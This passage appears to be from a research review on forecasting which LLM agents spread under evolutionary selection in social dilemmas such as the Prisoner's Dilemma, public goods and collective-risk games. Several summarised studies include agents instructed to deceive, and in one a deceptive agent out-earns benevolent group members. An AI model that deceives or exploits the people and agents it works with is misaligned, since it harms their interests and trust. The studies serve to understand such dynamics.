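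Results also differ between model versions, but not in a consistent direction. With the direct prompt and an aggressive majority, aggression won 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 22% with its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini. It won 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With rewritten strategies, though, aggression won 50% of runs with the older Claude model and 59% with the newer one. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models produced worse outcomes.

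Part of the difference between versions may come from how the strategies were translated into code. Willis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to translate every strategy, while the study of Western models used each provider's own model. In that study, a provider's result could reflect the code its model wrote as well as its strategy.

*Not a Monolith* avoids this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini as the translator throughout. With the direct prompt, an equal mix and no noise, the share of runs won by aggression ranged from 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5.0%, the same as for the four Western models, so knowing a model's country of origin would not have improved the forecast. As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model retranslate about a tenth of the strategies, and the aggressive share in this comparison changed by at most four percentage points.

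### How the rules change which models spread

Changing the rules under which agents meet can reverse the forecast for the same set of models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (one with reasoning and one without). The models played four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Every model was told to maximise its own points.

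Tewolde and colleagues then ran the replicator equation in 1,000 discrete steps from an equal mix of the six. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when every player defects and 1 is the payoff when every player cooperates.

| Rules | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator may act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

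In one-round games, the forecast is defection. GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often, and selection removed it. In repeated games, where each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another and the models saw the last three rounds, selection favoured the models that sustained cooperation.

The opposite happened when researchers trained language models against each other in repeated games, as described in the previous section. Training can produce behaviour that none of the original candidates showed, while selection can only make some of those candidates more common than others.

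The starting mix of models also matters. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under these rules, but note that universal defection remains one too. Their result from an equal mix of six models doesn't show that a market already full of defectors would recover. The payoff estimates are also rough, since each combination of models played only three times.

A model's average score in such a tournament can be a misleading guide to whether it will spread. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mix. But Qwen3-30B lost the partners it did well against as selection changed the population, and it finished second from last.

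Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had each agent write a program to play on its behalf and let the programs read each other's code. The agents were all copies of the model Kimi K2, each with one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without exploiting anyone, or to deceive where that helped. They played ten games in a row and could rewrite their programs after each one.

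In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator equation had two stable populations, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive, so the forecast depends on the starting mix. The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Every starting mix led to a population of pure payoff maximisers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like Tit-for-Tat are easy to write as programs, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions and movement. (Their paper prints the equation without its bracket. In that form the shares would not add up to one, so this is presumably a misprint.)

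### Cooperation after a period of defection

In most tournaments agents meet for a fixed number of rounds, but in real markets they can often leave and start again with a new partner, which weakens the threat of punishment. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a version of this problem. Each agent has a fixed sequence of m actions, such as defect, defect, cooperate, and repeats the last one forever. Two partners follow their sequences as long as their actions match. If their actions differ, both go back to the beginning.

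A defector can exploit a sequence that starts with cooperation by earning 5, restarting and earning 5 again. A stable cooperative sequence therefore has to begin with a period of mutual defection, which Russell and colleagues call hazing. The low payoffs at the start discourage restarting. Russell and colleagues' stability condition requires at least two initial rounds of defection when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and agents are very patient, so no cooperative sequence of only two actions can be stable.

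They derive an exact condition for the most cautious cooperators, which defect m − 1 times and then cooperate. These gain on pure defectors when their share, multiplied by the following number, is larger than the defectors' share:

φ = [ (R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1)) − (T − R) ] / P

As before, T, R and P are the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and γ is the discount factor. The first term is what later cooperation adds, and T − R is the gain from exploiting a cooperator once. Other sequences don't affect the comparison, because both types earn the same against them. For γ = 0.9, the condition gives:

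| Length of the sequence | Share of the two types that cautious cooperators need |
|---|---|
| 2 | never enough |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 10% |
| very long | 6% |

Russell and colleagues say that pure defection dies out when sequences become very long, but under their formula this also requires agents to be almost perfectly patient. At γ = 0.9, the threshold never falls below 1/17, however long the sequences are, so a population made up almost entirely of pure defectors stays that way.

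They also prove that every strict Nash equilibrium of this game is stable, count the stable sequences, and prove convergence for some restricted lengths. Populations don't usually reach the best of these sequences, because sequences with more hazing than necessary have larger basins of attraction. A forecast of eventual cooperation should therefore allow for a period of defection that lowers payoffs at the start of each relationship.

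### Groups and last-round failures

Pairwise payoffs can lead to wrong forecasts when several agents share one outcome. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had groups of four agents maintain a common resource. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38. This happened even though the agents could send messages, which had been enough to eliminate the deceptive type in the two-player game.

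*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured payoffs for every mix of two models in groups of six. The models tested were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

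Selection favoured different models depending on the size of the population. All members of a group face the same outcome, so the model that contributes least earns the most in its group. When the population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its group. At p = 0.9, groups of models chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

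In a population of 30 with random groups, agents also compete with members of other groups, and being in a failed group puts them at a disadvantage. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share, when p was 0.5 or 0.9. The switch to this model came at a population of only seven or eight agents. The replicator equation assumes a very large population, so it should be a poor guide to a market with a few firms that all share the same risk. The winners also changed when Huynh and colleagues weakened selection or removed a candidate.

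Many of the failures in mixed groups had little to do with the temptation to defect. Qwen3-235B usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a group with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this leaves the total at 118, 2 short of the target. At p = 0.9, keeping those last 2 units lowers Qwen3-235B's own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. These groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it.

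Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of the 323 failed groups that included Qwen3-235B would have succeeded if each of its last-round zeros had been a 2. Average payoffs don't show why a group failed, so a forecaster relying on them alone could mistake this coordination failure for defection and recommend stronger punishment, when showing the agents a running total might be enough.

### When no selection is taking place

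Researchers sometimes compare evolutionary forecasts with the behavior of models that nobody is selecting. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models each play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. They multiplied all the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives, and in the replicator equation it changes only how fast the population changes.

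In a finite population, larger payoffs also make agents more likely to copy whoever is ahead, which strengthens selection relative to chance. In Han and colleagues' baseline, which used this kind of imitation among four classic strategies, defection increased with the stakes. On average, though, the AI models' play resembled Always Defect less often as the stakes rose. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 accounted for most of this decline. Across the ten payoff scales, Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

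This result does not show that a selection forecast failed, because no model gained or lost users during the experiment and different models never met. Han and colleagues make the same point, describing the baseline as selection among rules and their data as the behaviour of fixed agents. A selection forecast fails if the payoffs are right and users respond to them, but the shares still move in a direction it did not predict. Testing this requires adoption data, such as the growth of share ratios described above.

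The experiment undermines the shortcut of measuring a payoff table at one scale and multiplying it by a constant to use it at another. This works in theory, but if the models play differently when the payoffs are larger, the old table no longer describes them. A forecaster also can't fill in the table from the labels in the models' instructions, because at the two smallest scales all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

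Four of Huynh and colleagues' five models contributed about as much when the risk, p, was zero as they did at other levels, although contributing could then only cost them money. Four also contributed nearly the same amount at every positive level of risk, although a group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5. A forecast that these agents would work out the best response would therefore have been wrong. But the selection reading assumes fixed behaviour, which also makes the payoff table easier to measure.

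However, the behaviour was fixed only for a given prompt. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the instructions neutrally and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. A forecast should therefore treat a model given that added sentence as a different type of agent, with its own row and column in the table.
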